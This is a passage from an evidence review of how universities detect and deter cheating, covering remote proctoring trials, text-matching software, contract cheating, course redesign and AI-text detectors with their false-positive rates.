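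The retests and the answer-sheet comparisons are good evidence that close supervision of a controlled room reduces cheating itself as well as the number of students caught. However, all of these studies predate wearable devices that can answer exam questions. Smart glasses can look like ordinary glasses and connect the wearer to an AI model, so a student can get outside help without a visible phone or a glance at a neighbour.

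Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) reported in September on a case involving AI glasses in New Zealand. An assessment expert called the case "the tip of the iceberg", said that banning the technology would not solve the problem, and warned that wearable AI had dealt traditional exams a death blow. One case can't show how many students use such glasses, and it falls well short of supporting the expert's warning.

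Still, smart glasses would undermine most of the controls that worked in these studies. Random seats and different questions stop students from using each other's answers, but an AI model can answer whatever questions a student gets. Students who used the same model might share many right answers wherever they sat, and neighbours' answers would be no more alike than anyone else's. If students who used to copy from a neighbour switched to smart glasses, shared mistakes would become rarer, and the university might conclude that its supervision had worked.

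## Remote proctoring by camera and software

When students take an exam at home, the university can't assign seats, clear the desk or check who else is in the house. Remote proctoring tries to make up for this with recordings, and it spread quickly when the pandemic closed campuses. The chief executive of Proctorio, which sells proctoring software, told The New York Times that the number of tests the company proctored rose by 900% between 2019 and 2020, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Discouraging Student Cheating Online Without Surveillance*.

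### From a webcam recording to a suspicion score

Proctorio runs as an extension in the student's web browser. During the exam it records video and sound and logs activity on the computer, such as typing, pasting text or leaving the exam window. It uses these recordings to estimate, for example, how much the student's head and eyes move, whether a second face appears and how loud the room is.

According to Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, the software counts each student's abnormalities, which are behaviours that differ from the group's average. It also calculates a suspicion level from 0 to 100, using weights the teacher sets for each measurement. By default, a level up to 35 is low, 36 to 59 is medium, and 60 or more is high. A member of staff can then watch the recording, with the suspicious moments marked, and decide whether the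 student cheated.

A suspicion level of 60 does not mean a 60% chance that the student cheated. If the teacher gives more weight to sound, a student on a noisy street gets a higher level without doing anything differently. The software also compares each student with the group, so if most of the class glances sideways at forbidden notes, it would not count those glances as abnormal. An honest student who works out answers on paper may stand out in that class for looking down.

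Some students fear that such software treats certain groups unfairly. Woldeab and Brothen (2021), in *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring*, compared students' scores on two Proctorio measures in a large online course at an American university. Non-white students scored slightly higher on both measures and first-generation college students scored slightly lower, but the differences were not statistically significant. We can't tell from average scores how many honest students in each group looked suspicious to the software.

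### The Twente experiment

Bergmans and colleagues staged cheating at the University of Twente in the Netherlands to measure how much of it proctoring software catches. Thirty of the 720 students on the computer science degree took a mock test as paid volunteers. The researchers asked six to cheat using technical methods of their choice and let them plan together. Five others answered honestly but acted nervously, to test whether nervous behaviour triggered false alarms. The remaining 19 took the test as they would a real exam.

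The software flagged nobody. The six cheaters had suspicion levels between 13 and 48, and an honest student had the highest level in the group, 51. Six staff members also reviewed the recordings, with one reviewer per recording, without knowing what each student had been told to do. They caught one cheater, whom the system had locked out several times during the test, and wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students. The software's sensitivity and false positive rate were therefore both 0%, while the reviewers' were 17% and 4%.

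Bergmans and colleagues then adjusted the software's settings separately for each of the six cheaters, trying to move that student into the top fifth of suspicion levels, the share of recordings that Eindhoven University of Technology recommends checking by hand. Staff could not do this in a real exam, because they would not know who had cheated. For three of the six, no settings worked. Under the default settings, only one of the six was in the top fifth, about as many as staff would expect from picking recordings at random.

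The reviewers did poorly partly because they relied on the software. They watched a recording in full only if its suspicion level was above 30. For levels from 21 to 30 they looked only at the moments the software had marked, and at 20 or below they spot-checked the recording. One cheater had a level of 13 and two had levels of 25, so the reviewers saw little of what these three did. The reviewers also found watching whole recordings so boring that they all ended up clicking through the marked moments instead. Human review can correct false alarms, but it is much less likely to catch a cheater whom the software has rated as unsuspicious.

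Six cheaters are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. Software that caught a third of such cheaters would miss all six about 9% of the time. The lack of false alarms among the 24 honest students is also inconclusive. Software that wrongly flagged 10% of honest students would flag none of the 24 about 8% of the time, but it would flag about 100 in an exam with 1,000 honest students.

The volunteers also knew more about computers than most students and could compare ideas, and some may have volunteered to prove the software useless. With no grade at stake, they may have been calmer than real cheaters. However, an earlier, more informal check had suggested that Proctorio could hardly detect simple, non-technical methods either, so ordinary students might not need much skill. The experiment is good evidence that a capable, motivated student can beat this kind of software, but it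 gives only a rough idea of how often the software misses cheating by other students.

### Deterrence by belief

Most of the Twente volunteers nonetheless thought that Proctorio would prevent cheating. Bergmans and colleagues therefore compare online proctoring to a placebo. Software with a sensitivity near zero can still deter students who think it works.

The comparison with a placebo is only partly right, because a placebo has no active ingredient, while the software can catch some cheaters. Bergmans and colleagues accept that it would easily catch some casual cheating, such as two students sitting together and openly sharing answers, though none of the six cheaters tried this. Only technically skilled students would be deterred solely by the belief that the software would catch them, and they are the most likely to find out that it wouldn't. Bergmans and colleagues suggest that a person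 watching a small group live, without recording anything, would deter students just as well.

Their experiment did not measure deterrence, because the cheaters had been told to cheat. Humbert and Lambin came closer in *Distance Exams*. They identified students who had cheated in earlier online exams and warned a randomly chosen half of them before the final. Preliminary results indicated that the warning worked. These students had learned that someone had noticed them, which is a more convincing threat than a camera that may not work.

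### What happens to scores

If proctoring deters students from cheating in real exams, scores should fall. In *Examining the Effect of Proctoring on Online Test Scores*, Alessio, Malay and colleagues (2017) studied 147 students in nine sections of an online medical terminology course. After adjusting for the difficulty and length of the tests, they found that students scored 17 points lower out of 100 with video proctoring than without it. Students also used 20% of the time allowed when proctored, compared with 41% when not.

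The instructors chose which tests to proctor, so some of the difference could reflect how they taught or marked. But the difference also appeared between tests within the same section. One instructor used software that restricted the browser without recording video, and scores in that section did not fall. That result would make sense if students cared more about being filmed than about losing access to other websites, but one section is too little evidence to show that they did.

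Alessio, Malay and colleagues (2018) later used a stronger design in *Interaction of Proctoring and Student Major on Online Test Performance*. They assigned six sections of a similar course, with 97 students in total, to different sequences of proctored and unproctored quizzes, and every student took two of each. Proctoring made no significant difference on the first two quizzes, but on the third and fourth, unproctored students scored 7 and 9 points higher. The later quizzes covered harder material, so students had more to gain from looking up the answers, and they had also had more time to learn what cheating would go unnoticed.

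Dendir and Maxwell (2020), in *Cheating in online courses*, compared exam scores in two online courses before and after the university introduced webcam recording. Scores fell in both, by 10 to 20% on average according to Bergmans and colleagues. Students' characteristics also predicted their scores better under proctoring, as we would expect if cheating had previously raised some students' scores above what their ability and preparation would produce.

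Human proctors may have a larger effect than software. *Can we stay one step ahead of cheaters?* (Vazquez and Chiang, 2021) describes one experiment in a face-to-face economics class with live proctors and another in an online class with web-based proctors. In the face-to-face class, unproctored students scored between 11 and 15% higher than proctored students on each of three exams. Bergmans and colleagues report that in the online class, unproctored students scored 5% higher on one exam and less than 1% higher on another. But the two classes differed in more than the type of proctor. Students who meet every week can more easily arrange to take an unproctored exam together, so the live proctors may have had more cheating to prevent.

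Estimates of the advantage students gain from taking an exam unproctored vary widely. *Learning to Cheat*, by Chen, Azad and colleagues, lists studies that found no advantage and one, of 276 engineering students, that found an advantage of 37.5 points. The meta-analysis of 49 studies mentioned earlier found an average of a fifth of a standard deviation, while the 17-point difference in the medical terminology course was more than one standard deviation. The type of question probably explains part of this variation. A medical term takes seconds to look up, whereas much of the research on intelligence tests has used reasoning problems, which are hard to cheat on.

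### Cheating or anxiety

Scores could also fall because a camera or a proctor makes honest students nervous. If so, part of the gap reflects harm to those students rather than less cheating.

Sarmiento Barbieri, Chiang and Vázquez (2024), in *Do Human Proctors and Anxiety Affect Exam Scores in Open-book Online Exams?*, tried to separate the two explanations. In an economics course in Illinois in 2023, each student was randomly assigned one of three midterms to take on a laptop in a classroom, under a human proctor. The other students took the same exam at the same time without supervision. Students could always use notes and textbooks but were not allowed to collaborate. The 567 students who agreed to take part scored 7.8 points lower when proctored.

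The students also filled in a questionnaire about test anxiety. Those with low anxiety scored about 4 points lower under a proctor, and those with high anxiety scored about 11 points lower. If anxiety had no effect on the low-anxiety students' scores and explained the whole difference between them and the other students, it would account for roughly half of the average drop, leaving the other half to be explained by cheating.

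Even this split is uncertain, because only about 9% of the students had low anxiety and the differences between the groups were barely significant. Anxious students may also have cheated more when they had the chance. On the questionnaire, for instance, students report whether they think during important exams that they may fail, and students who expect to fail have more reason to cheat. Sarmiento Barbieri and colleagues did not observe who cheated, so a larger fall among anxious students fits both explanations.

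Woldeab and Brothen found that among 237 students who took their exams under Proctorio, the more anxious ones did worse. Worry about a false accusation of cheating was unrelated to scores. Once they accounted for ability, preparation and earlier exam results, anxiety no longer predicted the final exam score. But the students had taken the earlier exams under Proctorio too, so if the camera had lowered anxious students' marks all term, adjusting for those marks would have removed that effect from the results. The study also had no unproctored group for comparison.

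*Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* reports better evidence, from an experiment in which cheating brought no reward because participants were paid the same whatever their score. Webcam proctoring had no significant overall effect on scores, so a camera does not seem to do much harm by itself. However, a graded exam is more stressful than a paid study, and a camera might matter more there.

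The timing of the gap also points towards cheating. Students should find a camera most unsettling when it is new, but in the 2018 study by Alessio and colleagues it made no significant difference on the first quiz. Unproctored students also took longer on every later quiz, as they would if they were looking things up. Chan and Ahn object that people at home may take longer because of breaks or interruptions. That could explain the extra time, but not their higher scores. Cheating therefore probably accounts for most of the gap in courses where answers are easy to find, although we can't tell exactly how much from these studies.

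### Unsupervised exams before and after ChatGPT

Chan and Ahn argue that unsupervised exams can still rank a class correctly. They base this on 18 courses that moved online in spring 2020, where scores before and after the move had a correlation of 0.59. In semesters with only in-person exams, the correlation between first-half and second-half scores was 0.74, so the online exams lost some accuracy but still measured much the same thing.

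Chan and Ahn also looked for signs that weak students cheated more, as they might because they have more to gain. Such cheating should raise their online scores towards those of better students, making a graph of online against in-person scores flatter at the low end. Chan and Ahn found no such flattening. They concluded that cheating was either uncommon or did little to raise scores, perhaps because a student who has not followed the course can't make much use of a textbook during an exam.

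A chatbot removes that obstacle because it can answer questions the student does not understand. *Unmonitored Online Exams* (Lannin, Flinn and colleagues, 2026) compared two sections of a personality psychology course that had taken identical in-person exams during the semester. The 153 students in the spring 2022 section took the final exam in person, while the 160 in the spring 2023 section, held after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, took it online without monitoring.

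The online group scored significantly higher on the final. Earlier exam results correlated strongly with the in-person final but only weakly with the online one. Whether students took the final online or in person predicted their scores better than their previous performance did. The students' ranking therefore did not hold in this course, so moving the grade boundaries could not have fixed the problem.

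Unlike Chan and Ahn, who followed the same students from one kind of exam to the other, Lannin and colleagues compared two groups of students. They studied a single course and did not observe whether anyone used ChatGPT. Still, their results fit the sharp drop in scores in Roberto Serrano's economics class at Brown University, where an in-person final followed a take-home midterm. Svrluga (2026) reports in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* that nearly half the class had perfect scores on the midterm. When Serrano and the teaching assistants gave the exam to ChatGPT, it solved one problem in the same oddly convoluted way that many students had. The student with the highest mark on the final, 95, had also scored 95 on the midterm, where the class average was 96.

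The students had signed an academic integrity pledge, which evidently did not prevent the cheating. The class was also about three times its usual size, and Serrano now wonders whether students signed up because the syllabus listed take-home exams. If so, the lack of supervision attracted students who intended to cheat as well as tempting those already in the class, and the course would be a poor guide to how many students cheat elsewhere.

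### How a class learns to cheat

After 2020, students gained access to ChatGPT and also years of experience with online exams. Chan and Ahn note that few of their students had much practice with such exams in spring 2020, so cheating may have increased later even without AI.

Chen and colleagues recorded such an increase within one semester, in autumn 2019, among 510 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois. The students took four unproctored exams, each a week before a proctored one. The exams drew questions at random from large pools, and many questions appeared in both kinds of exam. This let the researchers compare how well students did on the same questions with and without a proctor. They modelled the expected score of student *i* on question *j* as

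expected score = *σ*(*aᵢ* + *bⱼ* + *g* × *u*)

Here *aᵢ* is the student's ability, *bⱼ* is how easy the question is, *g* is how much easier questions become without a proctor, and *u* is 1 in an unproctored exam and 0 in a proctored one. The function *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. If *g* were 0.5, for example, a student who would score 80% on a question under supervision would score about 87% without it.

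On average, students scored 3.3 points higher when unproctored. Chen and colleagues estimated that this advantage grew from around zero on the first exam to about 3 points on the second, about 6 on the third and 7 on the fourth. Students also prepared less for the later unproctored exams, with the average number of practice exams falling from 5.8 to 3.6, while their preparation for the proctored ones stayed about the same.

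Cheating is the most likely explanation for the rise in scores on the unproctored exams relative to the proctored ones, although Chen and colleagues admit that they have no direct evidence of it. Each unproctored exam counted for only 2% of the grade, so students might have stopped preparing because they didn't care, but that should have lowered their scores. Students may also have grown more comfortable working at home, but comfort alone is unlikely to make up for studying less.

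Students could learn from each other that nobody got caught, collect answers to reuse, and come to feel that cheating was normal. In the choice model, these changes lower the perceived risk of cheating, the effort it takes and the reluctance to do it, respectively. The advantage grew even though every unproctored exam began with an honour pledge. Chen and colleagues also cite a study of 88 Mexican high schools in which some students received money for good results on a yearly test. The estimated share of cheaters among these students rose from 9% in the first year to 31% in the third, while it barely changed among students who received no money.

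Deterrence that depends on students believing they will be caught therefore seems fragile. A university that tests proctoring software for one exam may see scores fall, then lose the deterrent effect as students share what they learn about the software. None of the proctoring experiments described here followed the same students for several years, so how long the effect lasts is unknown.

### Different versions of the exam

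Giving students different questions, as Indonesia did in its national exam, may also help when nobody is watching. In the programming course, the advantage of taking an exam unproctored was largest on programming questions, which had the fewest variants. These questions were also the hardest and carried the most marks, so Chen and colleagues could not tell which of the three features mattered most.

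Vorsatz and Klijn (2024), in *Online Academic Exams*, tested the use of different question versions more directly in an unsupervised game theory final with 463 students at a Spanish university. Students could not return to earlier questions. Groups received different versions of each type of problem, and a version that one group had just finished went to another group in the next stage. If students passed on answers, the later group should have benefited.

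The later groups finished faster, but their marks were no higher. The faster times could mean that some students had received hints, or that they had become quicker as the exam went on. The number of versions made no apparent difference, so Vorsatz and Klijn suggest that as few as two may be enough to make cheating less effective.

However, different exam versions don't stop a student from asking a chatbot, so they protect against cheating much less now than when students mainly got help from each other.

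### The retreat from remote exams

Many universities kept the online exams they had introduced during the pandemic. For *Widespread use of summative online unsupervised remote (SOUR) examinations*, Newton and Draper sent British universities Freedom of Information requests about these exams. Of the 119 universities that replied, 93 still used remote online exams, according to Times Higher Education's *Most universities still use online exams despite cheating fears*.

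In August 2026 the think tank Policy Exchange published a report by Newton that urged universities to stop using unsupervised remote exams "immediately", according to Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests 'immediately', urges report* (2026). It also called on England's higher education regulator and the national quality agency to intervene. The report found that 70% of universities plan to continue with remote exams and only 10% use online invigilation for all of them, according to The Spectator Australia. The e-Assessment Association's *AI has exposed weaknesses in university assessment* agrees that a ban on AI is not credible where nobody can enforce it, but argues against simply returning to old exam methods.

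The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has more than 500,000 students worldwide, has decided that webcams are no longer enough to supervise exams. It reviewed its supervised remote exams and concluded that such exams had become harder to supervise effectively, according to The Accountant. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said that cheating methods were outpacing the safeguards and that AI had brought the problem to a "tipping point", according to Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026).

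Since March 2026 ACCA has held its scheduled exams in centres, according to its *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*, except in countries where it has no centre and still has to rely on remote proctoring. The decision reflects ACCA's judgement and not a controlled trial, but it is consistent with the Twente result that a determined cheater can get past remote proctoring.

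## Text matching, paraphrase and paid authorship

Test centres can't prevent cheating on essays, which students write unsupervised over days or weeks, so universities rely largely on text-matching software. Turnitin, the best-known product, compares each submission with billions of web pages and millions of earlier student papers.

### How the software finds a match

Vendors keep the details of their products secret, but a standard way of comparing documents works as follows. The software splits a text into overlapping sequences of words. Take this sentence from an invented source:

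*The factory closed because cheap imports had ruined its trade.*

With three words to a sequence, the first is "the factory closed", the second is "factory closed because", and the whole sentence gives eight. The software then hashes each sequence, which means turning it into a number by a fixed rule, so that the same words always give the same number. Suppose the eight numbers are

52, 17, 88, 34, 61, 9, 73, 40

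Storing every number for billions of pages would take too much space, so the software keeps a sample. One method is to keep the smallest number in every run of four neighbouring numbers. The first run in the example sentence is 52, 17, 88 and 34, so the software keeps 17. The sentence's five runs leave only 17 and 9. Keeping every fourth number would be unreliable, because a copied passage may start at a different point in the student's essay, and the two samples might then have nothing in common.

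Because this choice depends only on the words, a long enough copied passage leaves the same number in both samples wherever it appears. If each sequence has *k* words and the software keeps the smallest of every *w* neighbouring numbers, it will notice any copied passage of at least

*k* + *w* − 1

words, which in this example is six. Once an essay and a source share a number, the software compares the two texts directly, marks the words that match and reports them as a percentage of the essay.

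Now suppose that a student copies the sentence but changes four words:

*The plant shut because cheap imports had wrecked its business.*

Only two of the eight sequences remain, "because cheap imports" and "cheap imports had". The software did not keep their numbers, 34 and 61, so it finds no match. The sentence's similarity score falls from 100% to 0%, although six of its ten words and the whole idea still come from the source. The student has learned nothing more about why the factory closed. Another student who had studied the closure and explained it independently would also score 0%.

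*Gauging the effectiveness of anti-plagiarism software* (Stapleton, 2012) used Turnitin's default minimum of six matching words in a row. A shorter minimum would catch more rewording, but it would also match more stock phrases. Matches longer than six words can also be innocent. Stapleton searched Google for the ten-word phrase "the purpose of this study is to explore whether the" and found 151,000 exact matches.

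A high score does not prove plagiarism either. One of Stapleton's students was expelled partly because 38% of an essay matched websites. Another student had an even higher score, but much of the matching text was material that the assignment had asked students to analyse. Reviewers who read the papers in Dee and Jacob's experiment found plagiarism in about half of those with scores of 15% or more, roughly a third of those with scores from 11 to 15%, and 16% of those with scores from 8 to 10%. The score is therefore useful for deciding which essays to read closely.

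### Whether the software deters copying

Software that misses reworded text could still deter copying if students fear it will catch them. Youmans (2011), in *Does the adoption of plagiarism-detection software in higher education reduce plagiarism?*, tested this in two classes at California State University, Northridge. The professor told a randomly chosen half of the students that the software would scan their term papers. The warning had no effect on plagiarism, contrary to Youmans's prediction.

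Random selection makes this better evidence than most, but both groups were in the same classes. If the warned students told the others, the warning may have deterred everyone equally, and the comparison would not show the effect. Two classes may also be too few to detect a modest effect. In a second study, students who knew more about the software plagiarised less on their first paper, but not on their second.

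Stapleton found the opposite in Hong Kong, in two classes of 22 graduate students taking the same course. Turnitin matched an average of 4.1% of the text in the class that knew it was being used and 12.1% in the class that didn't. Copying that Stapleton judged deliberate made up 0.2% of the text in the first class and 4.8% in the second. Careless citation did not differ significantly between the classes. That makes sense if fear of detection reduced deliberate copying, because fear can't deter people from mistakes they don't know they are making.

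However, the two classes belonged to different degree programmes, and two heavy copiers account for about half of the gap in deliberate copying. The students who knew about Turnitin could also run their drafts through it and revise them before submission. Some may have reworded copied passages until Turnitin no longer matched them. Stapleton could classify only matched passages, so the study would not have counted this copying.

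Other results are just as mixed. Dee and Jacob cite a study of Croatian medical students in which the plagiarism rate fell from 66% to 11% after staff warned them about penalties and the use of detection software. Stapleton describes a study in New Zealand in which Walker followed more than 500 students who all knew about Turnitin. Almost a third plagiarised in their first assignment. After the lecturer told them in writing that they had been caught, only a third of them stopped, although a sizable number never handed in a second assignment. *Originality Detection Software In A Graduate Policy Course* (2011) reports a fall in plagiarism that partly wore off.

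Goddiksen, Johansen and colleagues (2024) offer one explanation for the disagreement in *The dark side of text-matching software*. They summarize earlier research as showing that the software has helped mainly in places that previously did nothing about plagiarism. There is little evidence that it reduces plagiarism further where students already learn how to avoid it.

### Why the vendor's figures are ambiguous

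Turnitin's own figures look much better. One of the company's studies found that likely plagiarism fell by an average of 33.4% over five years at schools that used the software, according to Plagiarism Today's *New Turnitin Study on the Impact of Plagiarism Detection in Higher Education*. Turnitin's parent company also claimed a 45% fall in unoriginal content after six years of use.

The first of these studies counted a paper as likely plagiarism if more than half of its text matched other sources. A student who used to copy 60% of each essay would drop out of the count by copying 45% instead, rewording the copied text, buying essays or writing honestly. The count can't include schools without the software, so it doesn't show whether plagiarism would have fallen anyway.

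Some copying is missing from these figures. Susan Schorn, who coordinated writing programmes at the University of Texas at Austin, tested Turnitin in 2007 and 2015 and found that it missed a great deal of plagiarism, according to EdSurge's *Is Plagiarism Down?* (2015).

### A tutorial instead of a warning

Dee and Jacob's tutorial experiment, described earlier, is stronger evidence that a university can reduce copying. It covered 573 students at a selective American college in autumn 2007, none of whom knew they were in a study. Dee and Jacob paired the 28 courses by instructor where they could and otherwise by department or division, then randomly chose one course from each pair to receive the tutorial.

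The tutorial had 18 screens, which defined plagiarism and showed good and bad uses of a source side by side. It ended with a nine-question quiz that explained each answer. More than 97% of students completed it. The reduction of about two percentage points that Dee and Jacob found was spread across most of the course pairs. In 11 of the 14 pairs, the course without the tutorial had more plagiarism. It had less in one pair, and neither course had any in the other two.

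The tutorial most helped students with lower scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test. It cut plagiarism by roughly ten percentage points among those who scored below 1,200. These students made up less than a tenth of the sample, but the national average was 1,017, so the tutorial might reduce plagiarism more at a less selective college. No such college took part, so this is untested.

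Since every course collected papers electronically, a general fear of software can't explain the difference. The follow-up survey pointed to better knowledge rather than fear of detection. However, only about half the students responded, and an alternative analysis did find an increase in perceived risk, so education is the more likely explanation but not a certain one. It also fits the kind of plagiarism found, which was mostly scattered sentences and phrases. A student who doesn't know how to paraphrase could easily produce these by mistake, though few students would hand in a whole copied essay that way.

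### What honest students do

In 2020, Goddiksen and colleagues asked 3,424 students in seven European countries whether they had ever worried that an automatic check would lead to an accusation of plagiarism when they had not plagiarised intentionally. Among upper secondary students, 47% had worried at least once. Among undergraduates the figure was 55%, and in Ireland it was 85%.

These figures may be too high, because typically only 2 to 3% of the undergraduates contacted in a country responded, and worried students may have been more likely to respond. They may also be too low for students whose schools use the software, since some of those who answered "no" probably attended schools that didn't use it.

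Interviews with 36 students give some idea of the reasons. Many knew the penalties were harsh but did not know how their institution reached a decision, and several thought the software decided who had plagiarised. One Irish student remembered classmates panicking because Turnitin had matched the university's own cover sheet.

Some students changed how they wrote. A Danish undergraduate put 80 to 90 footnotes in a 12-page assignment to be safe, but doubted that this was good practice. A Hungarian student exchanged drafts with classmates to check for anything that looked like plagiarism. The University of Copenhagen's *Half of all students worry about plagiarism detection software* reports that students also described rewriting text unnecessarily to "outsmart" the software. The interviews that Goddiksen and colleagues quote contain much more about excessive citation than about rewording, and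 they can't show how common either habit is.

These habits complicate the evidence on deterrence, because if honest students reword legitimate summaries to avoid a match, average similarity scores fall even though nobody has stopped cheating. Worry does not seem to lead students to study citation rules. In an earlier study of 24 postgraduates, more than half had read up on citation after their university introduced the software, but those who were worried were not significantly more likely to have done so.

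One Danish school student thought that classmates plagiarised less in work they submitted through the school's online system, which had built-in text matching, and more in work they handed in some other way. This suggests deterrence and perhaps some displacement. It is one person's impression, but it compares the same students under two levels of surveillance, which larger studies have rarely done.

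### Whether text matching pushed students to buy essays

Robert Clarke and Thomas Lancaster, who coined the term "contract cheating", titled a 2006 paper *Eliminating the successor to plagiarism?* The word "successor" suggests that, as in the earlier model, students who can no longer copy safely pay a writer instead.

To find out whether this happened, researchers would need to know how many students bought essays before and after universities introduced the software, but the available estimates are too rough. Curtis and Clare (2017), in *How Prevalent is Contract Cheating*, combined surveys of 1,378 students and found that 3.5% had engaged in contract cheating, with rates from 0.3% to 7.9% across the samples. Of those who had, 62.5% had done it more than once, but this percentage is based on only about 48 students.

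A 2018 review by Philip Newton found that 15.7% of students in surveys since 2014 admitted to paying someone else to do their work, well above earlier levels. But the surveys asked different questions, and many relied on whichever students were easy to reach. Students in later surveys may also have been more willing to admit to cheating. The two largest Australian studies found rates of 5.78% and 7.53%, according to *What is contract cheating?* by TEQSA, the country's higher education regulator. The first also counted some sharing of work, and the second counted informal help as well as paid work. Curtis later estimated, in *1 in 10 university students getting away with online cheating*, that 8 to 11% of Australian students submit work by someone else and that universities fail to catch more than 95% of them.

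A survey that asked Australian students the same questions over about ten years comes closest to testing whether text matching pushed students towards paid writers. *Removing the opportunity for contract cheating in business capstones* (Baird and Clare, 2017) reports that the share who admitted to contract cheating fell from 3.5% to 2.8%. Text matching was spreading during this period, so the result counts against a large shift to paid writers. It doesn't rule out a small one, because students may have become less willing to admit to buying essays, and purchases might have fallen further without the software.

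University records miss much bought work, because staff rarely notice it unless they are looking for it. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith's *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (2018) describes two studies in which researchers gave bought essays to markers without mentioning contract cheating. In one, most of 26 bought history essays passed, and 23 of them had acceptable Turnitin results. In the other, ten markers read two bought assignments and none detected the cheating.

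Markers are much better at spotting bought work when they are told to look for it. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith (2018), in *Can markers detect contract cheating?*, gave seven experienced markers the same 20 psychology assignments, six of which the researchers had bought. The markers caught 62% of the bought work and wrongly suspected 4% of the students' own work. With so few markers and assignments, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 76%.

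In a larger study by the same researchers, 15 markers in four subjects caught 58% of bought work before a three-hour workshop and 82% after it. In the workshop, they discussed difficult cases and learned the right answers. The false positive rate fell from 17% to 13%, which was not a significant change. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

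In this study 30% of the assignments were bought, a much higher share than most surveys suggest. If a university had 1,000 essays, 35 of them bought, and its trained markers did as well as those in the study, they would flag 29 bought essays and about 125 honest ones. Fewer than one in five of the flagged essays would have been bought. Asking every marker to be suspicious would catch more cheating, but staff would need further evidence, such as a conversation with the student about the essay, before they accused anyone.

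None of this research shows that text matching led students to start buying essays. This is plausible, since the students in Rigby and colleagues' choice experiment responded to the risk of getting caught, but nobody has compared purchases at universities that adopted the software with those at similar universities that did not.

But the shift from copying to paid authorship may be limited. Software can't push students towards hiring a writer unless it deters copying, and in Youmans's study, students warned about the software copied as much as the others. Students who copy because they don't understand citation have no reason to hire a writer. Those who want to avoid detection may find it cheaper to reword what they copy, so surveillance is more likely to lead them to conceal copying than to pay for work.

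### Redesigning a course to make bought help less useful

Universities can also reduce contract cheating by changing the assignment. Baird and Clare describe a compulsory final-year business course at a large university in Western Australia, with about 2,500 students a year in Australia and overseas. Teams of students ran simulated companies, and a team whose company did well could earn full marks for the result, which was worth a quarter of the course grade.

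Students exposed the problem in 2015, when they complained in anonymous course feedback that other teams were paying outsiders to win for them. Text matching could not have found this, since the teams submitted business decisions, not prose. But the simulation's records showed that some teams had logged in unusually rarely and that teams in different classes had made almost identical decisions. Staff interviewed students with full marks and found that many could not explain how the simulation worked. The university investigated 183 alleged cases that year and annulled 51 grades.

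Staff redesigned the course over the following summer. Halfway through the simulation, one randomly chosen member of each team moved to another company, taking knowledge of the old team's methods. Each class had different market conditions, which made another class's winning decisions less useful. Students had a week to analyse another company instead of presenting their own. They took the weekly quizzes in the classroom under supervision rather than at home.

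A year later, the number of alleged cases had fallen to 27, even though the course had increased its surveillance. It had added automatic alerts for teams that played like experts, checks on how quickly students finished preparatory tasks and a form for anonymous tips during the semester. If students had kept cheating in the same way, these measures should have produced more cases, so the fall is better evidence of less cheating than a similar fall in Turnitin matches, which could also mean that cheating had become harder to find.

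The case can't show which change mattered, because the course introduced them all together, along with a handout on misconduct and its penalties. Baird and Clare also had no comparison course. The unusually intensive 2015 investigation may have frightened later students by itself, and its total may have been high because staff were uncovering a practice that had gone on for years. The evidence is good enough to justify trying a similar redesign elsewhere, but not to predict how much cheating it would prevent.

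Some outside helpers also adapted to the new design. In its first semester, a five-person team in Perth joined a private group chat with a self-described expert in Singapore, who gave advice tailored to that team's company. Two members, worried about getting caught, sent the course coordinator screenshots of the chat, without which the case might never have been counted.

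## AI-text detectors, rewriting tools and writing records

Like a paid writer, a chatbot produces a new essay for each assignment, but it takes seconds and is often free. Text-matching software finds no source for such an essay, so after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, many universities added AI-text detectors, which score the writing itself.

### How a detector scores a text

One approach measures how predictable the words are. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and usually picking a likely one, so its prose tends to be predictable. A detector can run a language model over a finished essay and record the probability of each word. For a text of *n* words with probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, the standard measure is

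perplexity = 1 / (*p₁* × *p₂* × … × *pₙ*)^(1/*n*)

Four words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8 have a perplexity of 4, as if the writer had chosen each word from four equally likely ones. Replacing the last word with a less likely one, with a probability of 1/128, doubles the perplexity to 8. Some detectors also use burstiness, which is how much predictability varies across the text. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, the detector GPTZero relies on both measures.

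But people can write predictably too. Learners of English often have a smaller vocabulary, which lowers the perplexity of their writing (*Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education*, 2026). Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, cites a test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native speakers. The figure for native speakers was 5%, according to Davison (2026) in *Why universities are turning off the ‘AI polygraph’*. False positives are also more likely in conventional genres, where most writers define a concept or describe a method in similar words, according to guidance from the University of Kentucky.

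The other approach is to train a neural network on many texts by people and by AI models, so that it learns whatever patterns separate the two. Pangram, a company whose detector works this way, compares the task to identifying an author by habitual choices. To lower the false positive rate, developers can search human writing for texts that the classifier wrongly flags, add them to the training data and repeat the process.

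A classifier may do worse on text from models released after it was trained. When OpenAI and Anthropic released new models, Pangram acknowledged that its detector had labelled some of their text as human-written, and it issued an update.

### How many of the accused are innocent

Both kinds of detector produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an essay counts as AI-written. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer honest students but misses more AI-written essays. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) measured this trade-off for several detectors. Raising Originality.ai's threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 cut its false positive rate from 0.27% to 0.11%, but increased the share of text by the AI model Claude Opus 4 that it missed from 30% to 42%. Since the same score can mean different things in different detectors, Jabarian and Imas suggest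 that an institution first decide what false positive rate it can accept and then set the threshold to meet it.

Even a low false positive rate can produce many false accusations when most students are honest. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, and AI wrote 100 of them, a share close to the 9% in the 2026 *Science* survey. If the detector has a false positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 80%, it flags 80 of the AI-written essays and 9 of the 900 honest ones, so about 10% of the accused students are innocent.

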